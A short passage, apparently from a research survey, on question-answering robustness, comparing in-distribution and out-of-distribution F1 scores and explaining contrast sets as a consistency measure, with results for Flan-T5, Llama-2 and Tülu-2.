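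Question answering had not reached this point. No reading-comprehension model, whether fine-tuned or given a few examples in the prompt, scored above 90 F1 while keeping a similar score on OOD data. Among models with at least 85 F1 on ID data, the best score on NewsQA was 66.6 F1, 24.9 points below that model's ID score. People also find NewsQA harder than SQuAD, so some of this loss may be unavoidable, but the gap leaves ample room for a robustness method to show a benefit.

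Gupta and colleagues also recommend contrast sets, which could reveal gains that an average score hides. A contrast set contains an example and slightly edited versions of it, usually with different correct answers, and a model gets credit only if it answers every version correctly. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 original questions correctly and 70 of their 100 edited versions. It could be right on both versions in anywhere from 60 to 70 pairs. A method that made the model more consistent could raise this score by up to 10 points while its accuracy on the original questions, on the edited ones and on average stayed the same.

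When Gupta and colleagues tested Flan-T5-11B, an 11-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions, its consistency was much lower than its score on the original examples. Asking it to explain its reasoning rarely helped. Llama-2 and Tülu-2, two newer model families, were even less consistent on average. The Flan-T5 tests included contrast sets for question answering, but no models trained with FreeLB or R3F, so it is still unclear whether either method makes answers more consistent.
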